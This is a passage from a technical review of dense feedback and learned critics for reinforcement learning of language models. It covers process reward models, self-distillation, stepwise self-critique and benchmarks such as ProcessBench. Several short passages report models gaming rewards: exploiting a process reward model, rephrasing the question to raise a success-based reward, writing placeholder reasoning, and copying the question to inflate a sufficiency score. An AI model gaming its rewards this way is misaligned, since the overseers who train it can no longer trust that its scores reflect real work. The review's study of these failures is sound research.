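The score measures how feedback changes the probability of a token, whereas a critic should measure how the token changes the probability of success. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two agree if the score is based on the ratio between the token's probability in attempts that will succeed and its probability in attempts that will fail. Tsao and colleagues estimated this ratio from a robot's real successes and failures. Self-distillation replaces those attempts with a model that has read a hint, and this model's token probabilities are not guaranteed to match those in successful attempts.

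Suppose a model solves 2z + 3 = 11 by writing "Let's think step by step", subtracting 3, and dividing by 2. The hint is "Subtract 3, then divide by 2; z = 4". A model that has read the hint might skip the opening phrase and word the steps differently, so many tokens of a correct solution could get negative scores.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how serious this is with a 20-billion-parameter model on a 2025 competition exam. They scored each attempt by comparing its token probabilities after a helpful explanation with those after a plausible but wrong one. An attempt's average score separated correct attempts from wrong ones about as well as chance, with an AUC of 50.5%. Five ways of training with such scores gave accuracies of 24.2–33.9%, while GRPO reached 64.2%. Most of the weight fell on the tokens the model had been least certain about.

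On biology questions, with a different model and the correct answer as the feedback, the AUC was 81–92% and training improved accuracy by 26.8–28.0%. The two experiments differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Still, the results suggest a quick check before training of whether the scores can separate good attempts from bad ones.

Other results cast doubt on what the model learns from rereading. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Ichihara and colleagues in which much of the benefit remained when the teacher was given a worked solution, sometimes deliberately corrupted, to a *different* problem. So some of the improvement must come from something more general than finding the mistake in this attempt, perhaps a better style of answer.

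### A verdict after every step

Reflexion and self-distillation are both applied only after an attempt is over. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to criticise itself while it works. After each step, the model writes a short justification and a verdict of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and it can use both in the next step.

The model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, first imitated about 5,000 solutions with critiques written by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct answers, for the right format, and for a final verdict that correctly judged its answer. The verdict reward applied only to the critique tokens. Otherwise, a model that reached a wrong answer and correctly rejected it would also be rewarded for the bad reasoning. As in TIPS, nothing checked the verdicts on earlier steps.

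The reward for accurate verdicts made the model much less lenient:

| Training | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-5's critiques | 98.8% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without the verdict reward | 95.7% | 21.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with the verdict reward | 89.8% | 42.6% |

The model still approved more than half of its wrong answers. In one solution, it wrote that 3 megaparsecs equal 3,000 parsecs and marked the step as correct, although the true figure is 3 million. In another, about a lottery, it proposed a shortcut for calculating a probability, rejected the shortcut in the next critique, and reached the right answer.

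Training raised accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.2% to 48.4%. The trained model scored 48.5% when told to leave out the critiques, so writing them while solving a problem made no difference to its accuracy. Learning to judge its reasoning may still have improved that reasoning, but the accuracy comparison has no version trained without the verdict reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers could have produced much of the gain.

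Xu, Lan and colleagues also tried using the verdicts as a dense reward for the reasoning. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 1.2 points, while the chance of at least one success in eight attempts fell by 0.5 points. They don't consider this a robust improvement.

### Rewarding thought for the progress it makes

A model that can criticise its own reasoning must also stop at the right point. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning traces of a 32-billion-parameter model into blocks at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", then stopped the model after a given block and made it answer at once. On problems where the model wrote more than 40 blocks, extra blocks often failed to raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it, so a model that writes "Wait" is not necessarily correcting anything. Stopping earlier and taking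 a majority vote over several quick answers worked better than continuing.

Their training method, *meta reinforcement fine-tuning*, rewards each block for its progress:

r(zⱼ; c) = J(μ(· | zⱼ, c)) − J(μ(· | c))

Here c is the question and the text before the block, zⱼ is the block, and μ is the same model when forced to answer immediately. J is how often those answers are correct. The full training goal is the usual outcome reward plus α times the progress of every block. A trace might look like this:

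| Block | Success if stopped before | Success if stopped after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up an equation | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| "Wait", checks the equation again | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Alternatively", tries a method that doesn't fit | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Returns to the equation and solves it | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 |

The formula starts each block from text written by the previous version of the model, so that a block is judged only by the progress it makes itself. Crediting every block with the sum of the gains would reward little more than the result, as with TD errors. The formula is short-sighted in the same way as the one-step value of computation, because a block that only prepares for a later discovery earns nothing.

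The method raised one 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.5% to 55.9%, compared with 55.0% for GRPO. It raised another's from 44.9% to 47.1%, compared with 46.0%. Both models had already had extensive training, and the gain over GRPO was about one point in each case. The trained model also needed about a fifth as many tokens as the original to reach the same accuracy on a 2024 competition exam. Simply penalising long answers lowered the first model's accuracy to 50.8%.

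That penalty treats all tokens alike, but a cost for length can work if the reward also measures usefulness. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe an earlier method by De Sabbata and colleagues that gives a chain of thought the reward

log [P(correct answer | question, thought) / P(correct answer | question)] − γ × (number of tokens)

If a 500-token thought raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the log probability rises by 1.1. With a penalty per token, γ, of 0.001, the length penalty is 0.5 and the reward is 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. If the probability was already 0.9, the log probability can rise by at most 0.1, which is less than the penalty. Models trained this way wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones.

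### One network or two?

A critic that shares a network with the reasoner can use everything the reasoner has learned, which can be an advantage. The stepwise critic was slightly better at finding errors in its own solutions than any of seven separate process reward models, most of them about five times its size. It scored 67.4% on a measure that balances accepting correct steps against catching wrong ones, compared with 65.9% for the best of the others. It also needed 28% less computation than a pipeline with a second model of the same size, and about half the memory.

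The comparison has weaknesses. The steps were shorter than those the other models had learned to judge. The labels came from GPT-5-mini, and the stepwise critic had learned from GPT-5, so the two might share biases. But with labels from Claude Opus 4.7 on one benchmark, the critic's score hardly changed. Self-distillation also suggests that sharing can help, because the teacher improves along with the student. By the end of training, the student was more accurate without feedback than the original teacher had been with it.

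The disadvantage is that a critic that uses the same network as the reasoner has the same false beliefs. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 wrong answers are slips, such as a dropped minus sign, and 40 come from false beliefs, such as the one about megaparsecs. Rereading may catch most of the slips, but the critic will approve the other 40 answers even if it checks them repeatedly.

A model's judgement can also be biased by what it has just written. When Hübotter and colleagues included the model's failed attempt in the teacher's prompt along with the feedback, the teacher's new solution produced the same output as the failed one in 30% of cases, compared with 10% without the attempt. The student that learned from this teacher was also less accurate, at 44.5% instead of 48.3%. Oh and Gobet cite a similar problem in reasoning models, which lose nearly 20% of their accuracy when they start with a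 poor approach and seldom recover by checking their work later. Oh and Gobet propose that a model should assess a problem before it begins, but they haven't tested this.

Training a model to reason can conflict with training it to criticise, because both change the same weights. Xu, Lan and colleagues therefore alternated between the two every 40 steps.

None of these experiments compares a shared critic with a separate one of the same size, data and training, so the net effect of sharing is unknown. The self-distillation results suggest that feedback from outside the network, such as a failed test or an error message, can limit the damage because it can expose a false belief that the critic and the reasoner share.

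## When is dense feedback better than the outcome alone?

A critic costs computation and can be wrong, so it is worth having only if the learner improves more with it than with the final result alone. DeepSeek did without one. Its R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks, and its training never scored an intermediate step. *DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among the project's unsuccessful attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a paper about how research ideas develop, summarises the reasons for abandoning them:

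- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- Rewarding steps with a learned model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and the model needs retraining, which complicates the whole process.

The difficulty of defining and judging steps matters most for critics that learn from step labels, and PRIME's critic doesn't need those labels. Any learned reward can be hacked, including one that scores only complete answers, and DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for complete answers too while R1 was learning to reason. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek added learned preference rewards only in the last stage, when the model could already reason well.

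R1's success doesn't show whether step scores would have helped. Cheng, Li and colleagues compared the options directly by training a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics. It reached 48.3% accuracy with outcome rewards, 49.3% with step rewards from a PRM, and 53.3% with both. The PRM-only result comes from a version saved before the model began to exploit the PRM. Step rewards alone were hardly better than outcome rewards, but adding them to outcome rewards raised accuracy by five points.

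### A critic that couldn't choose the next step

GRPO succeeds without a critic, even though more precise credit ought to help. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) explain this by showing that PPO's critic was assigning credit badly. They restarted a seven-billion-parameter model 256 times from each step of its solutions to competition problems, and treated the share of correct answers as that step's true value. With 256 restarts, this share is typically off by at most 0.03.

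The critic often rated hopeless positions as good, and vice versa. By the end of training, about 65% of its predictions were within 0.05 of the true value. In a second test, the model wrote five possible next steps from the same point, and the researchers checked whether the critic scored the best one highest. For most of training, the critic did little better than guessing, which would succeed one time in five. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorised common openings and couldn't generalise to the more varied text that followed.

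The usual measure of a critic's quality had not revealed the problem. *Explained variance*, the share of the variation in results that the critic's predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. But a critic can score well just by recognising easy questions. Suppose a model solves half of its questions 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.95 or 0.05 for every step, depending only on the question, has an explained variance of 0.81, but it can't tell a good step from a bad one in the same solution.

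Kazemnejad and colleagues then replaced the critic with nine fresh continuations from each step, written by the current policy, and left the rest of PPO unchanged. This version picked the best next step far more reliably and reached higher accuracy than both PPO and GRPO. Each round of training took up to twice as long with the seven-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a smaller one, but the larger model matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller one in about a third. The study is therefore evidence that accurate credit for each step helps, and that one kind of learned critic doesn't provide it well. The method requires restarting from the middle of an attempt, which a robot can't easily do.

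Later work has made critics for long tasks more stable. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that works in a Linux terminal, sometimes for more than 300 turns, alongside a critic of the same size. In an early run, a critic trained from scratch started with an explained variance of −33.6, so subtracting its predictions added noise instead of removing it. A critic pretrained on other tasks settled between 0.71 and 0.86. PPO's critic in the earlier study was in the same range, so this result doesn't show that the new critic could rank alternative steps. In runs with a smaller model, training the critic faster improved its predictions sooner but didn't raise the agent's rewards.

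The T1 agent could be trained with an imperfect critic because Yang and colleagues set λ to 1, which makes the critic only a baseline. The critic was still important because the agent tried each task only once per round, so there was no group average to compare each result with.

### What final results can teach in principle

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that a learner studying a fixed collection of past attempts doesn't generally need feedback on each step to learn efficiently. They compare two versions of the same data, one with a reward for every step and one with only the total reward for each attempt.

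Their method turns the totals into step rewards. It searches a set of candidate functions for one, r̂(s, a), whose values add up as closely as possible to the recorded total of each attempt, and then treats r̂ as the real step reward. With N attempts of H steps each, the error in the predicted average reward of a policy π is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N)

Here M is the number of candidate functions, which must include the true one, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C measures *coverage*, or how well the data represent what π would do:

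C = the largest value of [how often π takes action a in situation s] / [how often the recorded attempts do]

If π opens the cupboard first in 60% of its attempts and the recorded robot did so in 6%, C is at least 10.

C compares single steps, so it is much smaller than a comparison of whole attempts. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, both options lead to the same next situation, and the choices in the recorded attempts were random. A policy that always takes the first option is twice as likely to make each choice as a random one, so C is 2. The policy is about a million times as likely to make all 20 of those choices in a single attempt.

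It is surprising that single steps are enough, because errors within an attempt could cancel. If the fitted function overrated the beginning by 0.3 and underrated the ending by 0.3, the total would still be right. But when attempts with different beginnings pass through the same situation, the same endings follow all of them, so overrating only one beginning would make some totals wrong, and the fitting would correct it. The remaining errors mostly raise every beginning and lower every ending by the same amount, which doesn't change how policies compare.

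Learners that receive step rewards also need more data as C grows. Learning from totals alone therefore multiplies the data needed by at most a factor that grows as a power of H, the length of an attempt, but that factor can be large. If attempts become ten times as long and nothing else changes, 1,000 times as many attempts are needed for the bound to guarantee the same error.

The guarantee is also weak for language models. A model's situation is all the text so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same situation, and C becomes as large as the ratio for whole attempts. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie point this out for models that choose one token at a time. Step rewards don't remove the problem, so outcomes still aren't much worse in principle. But neither kind of data comes with a useful guarantee.

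The theorem also doesn't settle how fast a learner improves in practice. It concerns how much data an ideal fitting procedure needs, whereas GRPO doesn't fit a model of step rewards. In the theorem, the step rewards add up to the total, so it doesn't cover a teacher who marks a lucky guess as wrong and thereby supplies information that the total doesn't contain.

The coverage condition also leaves out exploration. If no recorded attempt ever opened the cupboard, C is infinite for any policy that does. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect their own data. It gives an algorithm that learns from totals alone, as long as some fixed mixture of situations and actions would cover everything the candidate policies might do. It also constructs a two-step task in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d, the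 number of features that determine the reward, if the learner sees only totals, but only as d² if it sees a reward for each step. A learner that first fits a reward model to the totals and then explores according to that model can get stuck, because it may never collect the data that would correct the model.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that the advantage of each step under any fixed policy μ is a safe dense reward when a learner can restart attempts to measure it. Over an attempt, these advantages add up on average to the learner's expected reward minus μ's. Since μ's expected reward is constant, the best policy stays the best. This isn't true of rewarding the success rate itself, which is why Setlur and colleagues' policy could gain reward by rephrasing the question. But if μ almost always fails, the advantages are as sparse as the outcome reward.

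### When success is close to zero

An experiment in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the starting success rate matters. The model solves a puzzle by generating a video of the solution, and a program checks whether the video follows the rules. After learning from example videos, the model solved 66.1% of mazes but only 2.4% of FlowFree puzzles, in which paths must connect pairs of coloured dots and fill the whole grid.

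The researchers then trained it with a version of GRPO and a reward of 1 for a correct solution. After 1,000 steps it solved 72.9% of mazes, but its success rate on FlowFree was still 2.5%. At a success rate of 2.4%, about two thirds of the groups of sixteen attempts at a puzzle would contain only failures, even if all the puzzles were equally hard.

They also tried giving partial credit. For FlowFree, the program scored whether the video kept the original dots in place, connected each colour, drew valid paths and filled the grid. With this reward, the model solved 7.9% of the puzzles. On Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, partial credit raised success from 2.9% to 6.1%. On mazes, where success was already common, the model reached 72.2%, no better than with the sparse reward. Partial credit therefore helped where success was rare, though most attempts at those harder puzzles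 still failed.

The T1 agent also learned from partial credit. Each of its training tasks had a program that ran several checks, and the reward was the number of checks passed divided by 20. The divisor was the same for every task because the task designers had given harder tasks more checks, so passing 10 of 20 checks earned 0.5 and passing 2 of 4 earned 0.1. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, the agent improved from 49.4% to 64.0%. An earlier run that rewarded only complete success had reached 47.2%.

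This is weaker evidence for partial credit than it looks, because the earlier run also started from a weaker model, at 43.8%, and used different training tasks, an untrained critic and a less stable training method. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no comparison in which only the reward differs. Most of the improvement came on tasks of medium difficulty, where success rose from 58% to 78%, compared with a rise from 30% to 33% on hard tasks.

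Partial credit can also favour the wrong strategy. Suppose a task has ten checks, each worth 0.05, and an agent must pass all ten to finish it. A cautious agent that always passes nine earns an average reward of 0.45. A bolder agent that passes all ten half the time and six otherwise averages 0.40. Training would favour the cautious agent, although it never finishes the task.

In both studies, the learner gets a score only after the attempt is over. The score distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure but doesn't show which step caused either, so the learner still has to work out how much credit each step deserves. The video model gave every part of an attempt the same credit, and T1 relied on its critic to assign credit.

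### Feedback after every move

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CubeBench*, tested feedback that does arrive at every step. Language models tried to solve a Rubik's Cube, and after each turn some of them saw how much a measure of progress had changed. The measure was the number of completed faces, the number of stickers in the right place, or an estimate of the distance to the solution. The models didn't train on these signals and could only use them while working on the cube. For cubes one to four moves from the solution, the success rates included:

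| Feedback after each move | GPT-5, cube as text | GPT-5, cube as a flat picture | Claude Sonnet 4, cube as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Completed faces | 85% | 55% | 10% |
| Correct stickers | 65% | 55% | 25% |
| Estimated distance | 50% | 45% | 20% |

Feedback helped GPT-5 a lot when it had to read the cube from a picture. When GPT-5 was given the cube as text, two of the three feedback signals made its results worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that these signals interfered with GPT-5's own strategy, which was often to write a program that searched systematically through possible moves. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 cubes per condition. If so, the fall from 75% to 65% is a difference of only two cubes and could easily be chance, but the fall to 50% is harder to explain that way.

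Every model failed on every cube that needed eight or more moves, with or without feedback. Solving a scrambled cube usually means breaking up parts that are already correct, so a good move can lower the number of correct stickers. The changes in that number still add up to the right total over a whole solution, as in potential-based shaping, but a model that follows each signal as it arrives will avoid moves it needs. GPT-5 solved 95% of these cubes once it could call a program that computed the solution, so it lacked a plan rather than more frequent feedback.

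### Conditions that favour dense feedback

The starting success rate has the clearest effect on whether dense feedback helps. When success is very rare, the learner learns almost nothing from the outcome alone. A critic that learns from outcomes can't supply the missing information, since it needs successes too. That information has to come from somewhere else, such as partial credit, demonstrations or easier tasks.

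Long tasks increase the need for dense feedback because credit for a single result has to be divided among more steps. They also make dense feedback harder to provide, because a critic has to judge situations less like those in its training data, and a simple measure of progress is more likely to be misleading.

How accurate a critic has to be depends on how many attempts are practical to run. Suppose a critic misjudges the advantage of a thought by 0.05, and more training doesn't reduce the error. Individual results scatter by about 0.5, so an average over n attempts containing that thought is off by about 0.5/√n. The critic is therefore more accurate than the average until n reaches about 100. If the critic is off by 0.2, the average becomes more accurate after about six attempts.

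Even a rough critic can be useful when attempts are slow. At 200 seconds each, 100 robot attempts take five and a half hours, and dense rewards roughly halved the practice that some robots needed. A batch of terminal tasks for T1 took hundreds of hours of computer time, so it also helps to learn more from each attempt there. Attempts at mathematics problems take much less time, and GRPO can average away a lot of noise. PRIME and P2T still improved on outcome rewards in mathematics, by about four and six percentage points respectively, but a critic that ranks steps little better than chance would help less than a few more attempts.

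## When does a critic trained on outcomes misjudge the reasoning?

A critic trained on outcomes learns to predict success, but people use its scores to judge reasoning. Even perfect predictions can mislead them, because a good or bad step may not change the chance of success. Real predictions also contain errors, since critics learn from noisy labels, from other policies' attempts and often from easier problems. All these errors exist before anyone trains a policy to raise the critic's scores.

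### Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer

If a model's answer is fixed before it starts to reason, its reasoning should get no credit for the result. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on what it has written. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token k and made the model answer at once. Let pₖ be the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. The measure is

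CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model gives its eventual answer a probability of 10% during the first half of its reasoning and 90% from then on. The divergence is 0.53 bits in the first half and zero in the second, so the causal importance is about 0.27. If the probability is 90% from the start, the causal importance is zero.

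*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether a reader can reach a clear answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if the two replies agree and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning that skips steps can still pass.

Researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 kinds, and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. On a number puzzle called futoshiki, another model of about the same size ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

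Yu and colleagues then trained the first model to answer without reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, this version was about 5 percentage points more accurate than the one that reasoned. Where at least one measure had ended high, the version that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. The true advantage of almost any thought on the low-measure puzzles is therefore close to zero. A critic that gives those thoughts different scores must be responding to something else, such as signs that the question is easy.

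A few examples of good reasoning largely fixed the problem. For eight puzzles where both measures were near zero, Yu and colleagues had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out its reasoning. They trained the small model to imitate that reasoning, but not the answers, and then repeated the outcome training. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. With the larger sets of examples, accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

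Adding either measure to the outcome reward generally improved both measures and left accuracy about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version that deleted paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

Outcome rewards can strengthen reasoning as well as weaken it. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, ordinary outcome training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The model probably couldn't solve these problems without working through them.

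### Right answers from wrong steps

Reasoning can affect the answer and still be wrong. Yu and colleagues show how the model, after training on MATH, calculated the area enclosed by y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|. It described the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which gives an area of 4.5. The region is actually a square standing on one corner, but its area is also 4.5, so an outcome label would count the solution as a success.

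In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often solutions with correct answers contain a wrong step. Twelve language models solved problems from four datasets, and three to five experts with doctoral-level training looked for the first wrong step in each solution. The researchers kept a solution only if three experts agreed. Of the solutions with correct answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of Olympiad-level problems.

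In fewer than 1% of cases, the answer was wrong but the experts found no wrong step. In mathematics, unlike robotics, a wrong answer is therefore good evidence of a mistake in the reasoning. On hard problems, though, getting the right answer is only weak evidence that every step was sound.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen language model team, studied how this affects critics by comparing three sources of step labels. "Best of 8" is the accuracy when the critic chooses among eight solutions. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy at finding the first error in flawed solutions and its accuracy at accepting sound ones.

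| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best of 8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of eight completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model that reads the steps | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the critics in opposite orders. Choosing among solutions is scored by the final answer, so a critic can lose a point for correctly rejecting a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The critics' scores on that test differ only slightly, and a simple majority vote beat all three, at 66.2%.

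Zhang and colleagues also looked at 259 Olympiad-level solutions that had right answers but wrong steps. A critic trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels identified the error in 1.2% of them, and a critic based on implicit rewards did so in 20.8%. Several critics of these two kinds gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these critics worked largely as outcome reward models.

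To address this, the team kept a training solution only if the completions and the language model pointed to the same first error. About 40% of the solutions passed. A critic trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the language model's labels. The team also used this filter for its final seven-billion-parameter critic, which identified the error in 56.0% of the 259 lucky solutions. The filter can't remove mistakes that both methods make, and it probably discards many of the hardest cases.

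### What a ProcessBench score means now

ProcessBench has become easier for recent models. In one comparison, Fan and colleagues' TIPS critic scored 85.2, below OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model (87.9), but above the much larger GPT-5.4 (79.4) and Claude Opus 4.7 (79.3).

Some of the remaining differences may come from different definitions of an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a critic that learned to mark the first unjustified step, even if the step is true. ProcessBench's experts count a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid. During training, the number of times the critic reported an error earlier than the experts rose from 158 to 379. The different definitions could explain this rise, but nobody has checked the early reports by hand.

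*OPV* (2025) found that most models trained for long reasoning scored above 90 at telling whether a ProcessBench solution contained an error, but that many struggled to locate it. It attributes the high scores to the age of the solutions, which came from models that made more elementary mistakes. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses frontier models' answers to difficult, mostly open-ended questions, and asks for a verdict on every step. A model can be good at solving problems and still miss errors when checking solutions. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 made relatively few errors of reasoning or structure in its own proofs, but overlooked many such errors in other proofs.

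### How eight completions mislabel a step

Labels from completions are also noisy. Suppose a step contains a mistake and the model recovers from it only 10% of the time. The hard label, which needs only one success in eight completions, is then "good" with probability

1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57

Hard labels also tend to place the error too late. If the chance of recovery stays at 10% after each later step, the first "bad" label falls on the right step 43% of the time and on the next one 25% of the time. In the other 32% of cases, it falls later still or never appears.

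A stricter rule causes a different problem:

| True chance of success after the step | Labelled good if any of 8 succeeds | Labelled good if at least 4 of 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | Almost never |
| 10% | 57% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 94% | 19% |
| 60% | Almost always | 83% |

On a hard problem, a model may succeed only 30% of the time even after a perfect first step. The stricter rule would usually label that step bad. This may be why, each time Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold, their critics got worse at both choosing solutions and finding errors. They recommend the lenient rule if completions are the only source of labels.

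*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses soft labels instead, on the grounds that the share of successful completions preserves information about uncertainty. But a step with a soft label of 0.5 may be correct if the rest of the problem is hard. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the difference between a *value model*, which predicts future success, and a process reward model, which should judge whether the current step is correct. In their experiments, soft and hard labels worked about equally well on unfiltered data, and hard labels worked much better after filtering. It is natural to use soft labels to estimate a value and hard labels to find mistakes.

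The distinction also affects how to score a whole solution. Multiplying the step scores makes sense if each is the probability that one step is correct, but if each is a prediction of final success, multiplying counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that, for critics trained on completions, choosing solutions by the last score alone worked better than using the product or the minimum.

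### A strong solver's critic is too lenient

The chance of success after a step depends on who finishes the solution. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, use this to split a critic's error into two parts:

r − q_new = (r − q_old) + (q_old − q_new)

Here r is the critic's score, q_old is the success rate of the policy that produced the training labels, and q_new is the success rate of the policy now using the critic. Suppose a strong solver recovers from a certain mistake 70% of the time (q_old = 0.70) and a weak one 10% of the time (q_new = 0.10). A critic trained on the strong solver's completions scores the step at r = 0.75, which is 0.65 too high for the weak solver. The critic's own error accounts for 0.05 of this, and the change of policy accounts for the other 0.60. More training data from the strong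 solver could remove only the 0.05.

Changing the policy also distorts comparisons between steps. If the strong solver succeeds 95% of the time without the mistake, avoiding it is worth 0.25. If the weak solver succeeds 60% of the time without it, avoiding it is worth 0.50, twice the value the critic learned.

Qiao and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with pictures. They compared a critic's scores with how often a much smaller model succeeded in 16 continuations from the same point. The scores were too high on average, especially on an unfamiliar set of problems. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found the same with two critics for written mathematics. In some cases, a critic predicted near-certain success where the model almost always failed.

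This matters when the score decides how much effort to spend. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a probability C of at least one success is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. With a predicted p of 0.5, five attempts are enough for a 95% chance. If p is really 0.1, five attempts give only a 41% chance, and 29 are needed.

Park and colleagues correct the critic's scores for a particular model. They let the model continue many times from different points in its solutions, record the success rates, and retrain only the critic's last layer on them. The new layer predicts a range instead of a single number. Its 10% quantile, for example, is a cautious estimate that the true success rate should exceed about 90% of the time. The correction has to be repeated for each new model, and it requires restarting the model from the middle of a solution.

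Qiao and colleagues train several critics and take a weighted average of their scores. A critic gets more weight if a separate network predicts that it will be reliable at that point, and also if its score is low. For two equally reliable critics with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, a plain average is 0.6, while one setting of their formula gives about 0.45. However, no weighted average can fall below the lowest score, and if all the critics learned from the same strong solver, even the lowest score may be too high.

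### Unfamiliar problems

A critic can also misjudge reasoning from the same policy that produced its labels if the problems are new. Qiao and colleagues left one set of geometry problems out of training. The critic's errors were centred on zero on familiar problems but were much larger on the geometry problems.

ProcessBench shows a similar decline as problems get harder. These are the scores that Fan and colleagues list for five critics:

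| Training signal | Grade school | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Implicit rewards, 3,200 solutions | 52.6 | 30.8 | 9.1 | 14.4 |
| Implicit rewards, 197,000 solutions | 56.8 | 44.8 | 30.3 | 34.0 |
| Human step labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Outcomes, with written reasoning before the verdict | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 |

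The critics started from different language models, so the training signal doesn't explain all the differences. Still, the critic trained on human labels generalized to Olympiad problems far better than the one trained on completions, even though its labels covered only MATH problems. The performance of the critic that reasons before giving a verdict fell least. On Omni-MATH, the critic trained on completions accepted 95% of the sound solutions but found only 4% of the errors, which shows how a critic can look reliable by approving nearly everything.

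With implicit rewards, the critic has to learn all 500 scores for a 500-token solution from one result. It can therefore fit its training data with scores that mean little on new text. The results above are consistent with this, since about 60 times as much data helped most on hard problems, but they don't show how well the critic fit its training data.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed the instability in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*. They trained a language model to tutor a simulated student who gradually reveals a mathematics problem. In one conversation, the scores of individual tokens, including words such as "with" and "please", kept changing during training. When they added up the scores within each of the tutor's replies, the first reply, which helped clarify the problem early, ranked highest from the 20th training step onwards.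 Across the tutoring data, the ranking of replies also settled much sooner than the ranking of tokens.

They therefore give credit to whole replies. One version splits the final reward into shares using the same exponential weights as Jia and colleagues, but applies them to these sums. If the sums are 2, 1 and 0 and the constant that divides them is 1, the three replies receive about 67%, 24% and 9% of the reward. Crediting whole replies makes the scores steadier, but they no longer show which sentence helped.

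### Luck and hidden facts

The student in this experiment also adds luck to the outcome. Wang and colleagues point out that users with the same goal may phrase their requests and replies very differently, and that the tutor can't see the goal itself. A good question may get a confusing reply, and the conversation then fails. Dividing the final reward into shares doesn't help, because if that reward is zero, every reply gets zero.

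If the luck has nothing to do with what the tutor thought, it averages out over many conversations. Hidden facts are more dangerous when they affect both the thought and the result. Suppose the tutor can read a student's earlier sessions but the critic sees only the current one. The tutor thinks "go back to basics" mostly when it knows that the student is struggling:

| Student | Success with the thought | Success without it |
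|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 40% (90 conversations) | 30% (10 conversations) |
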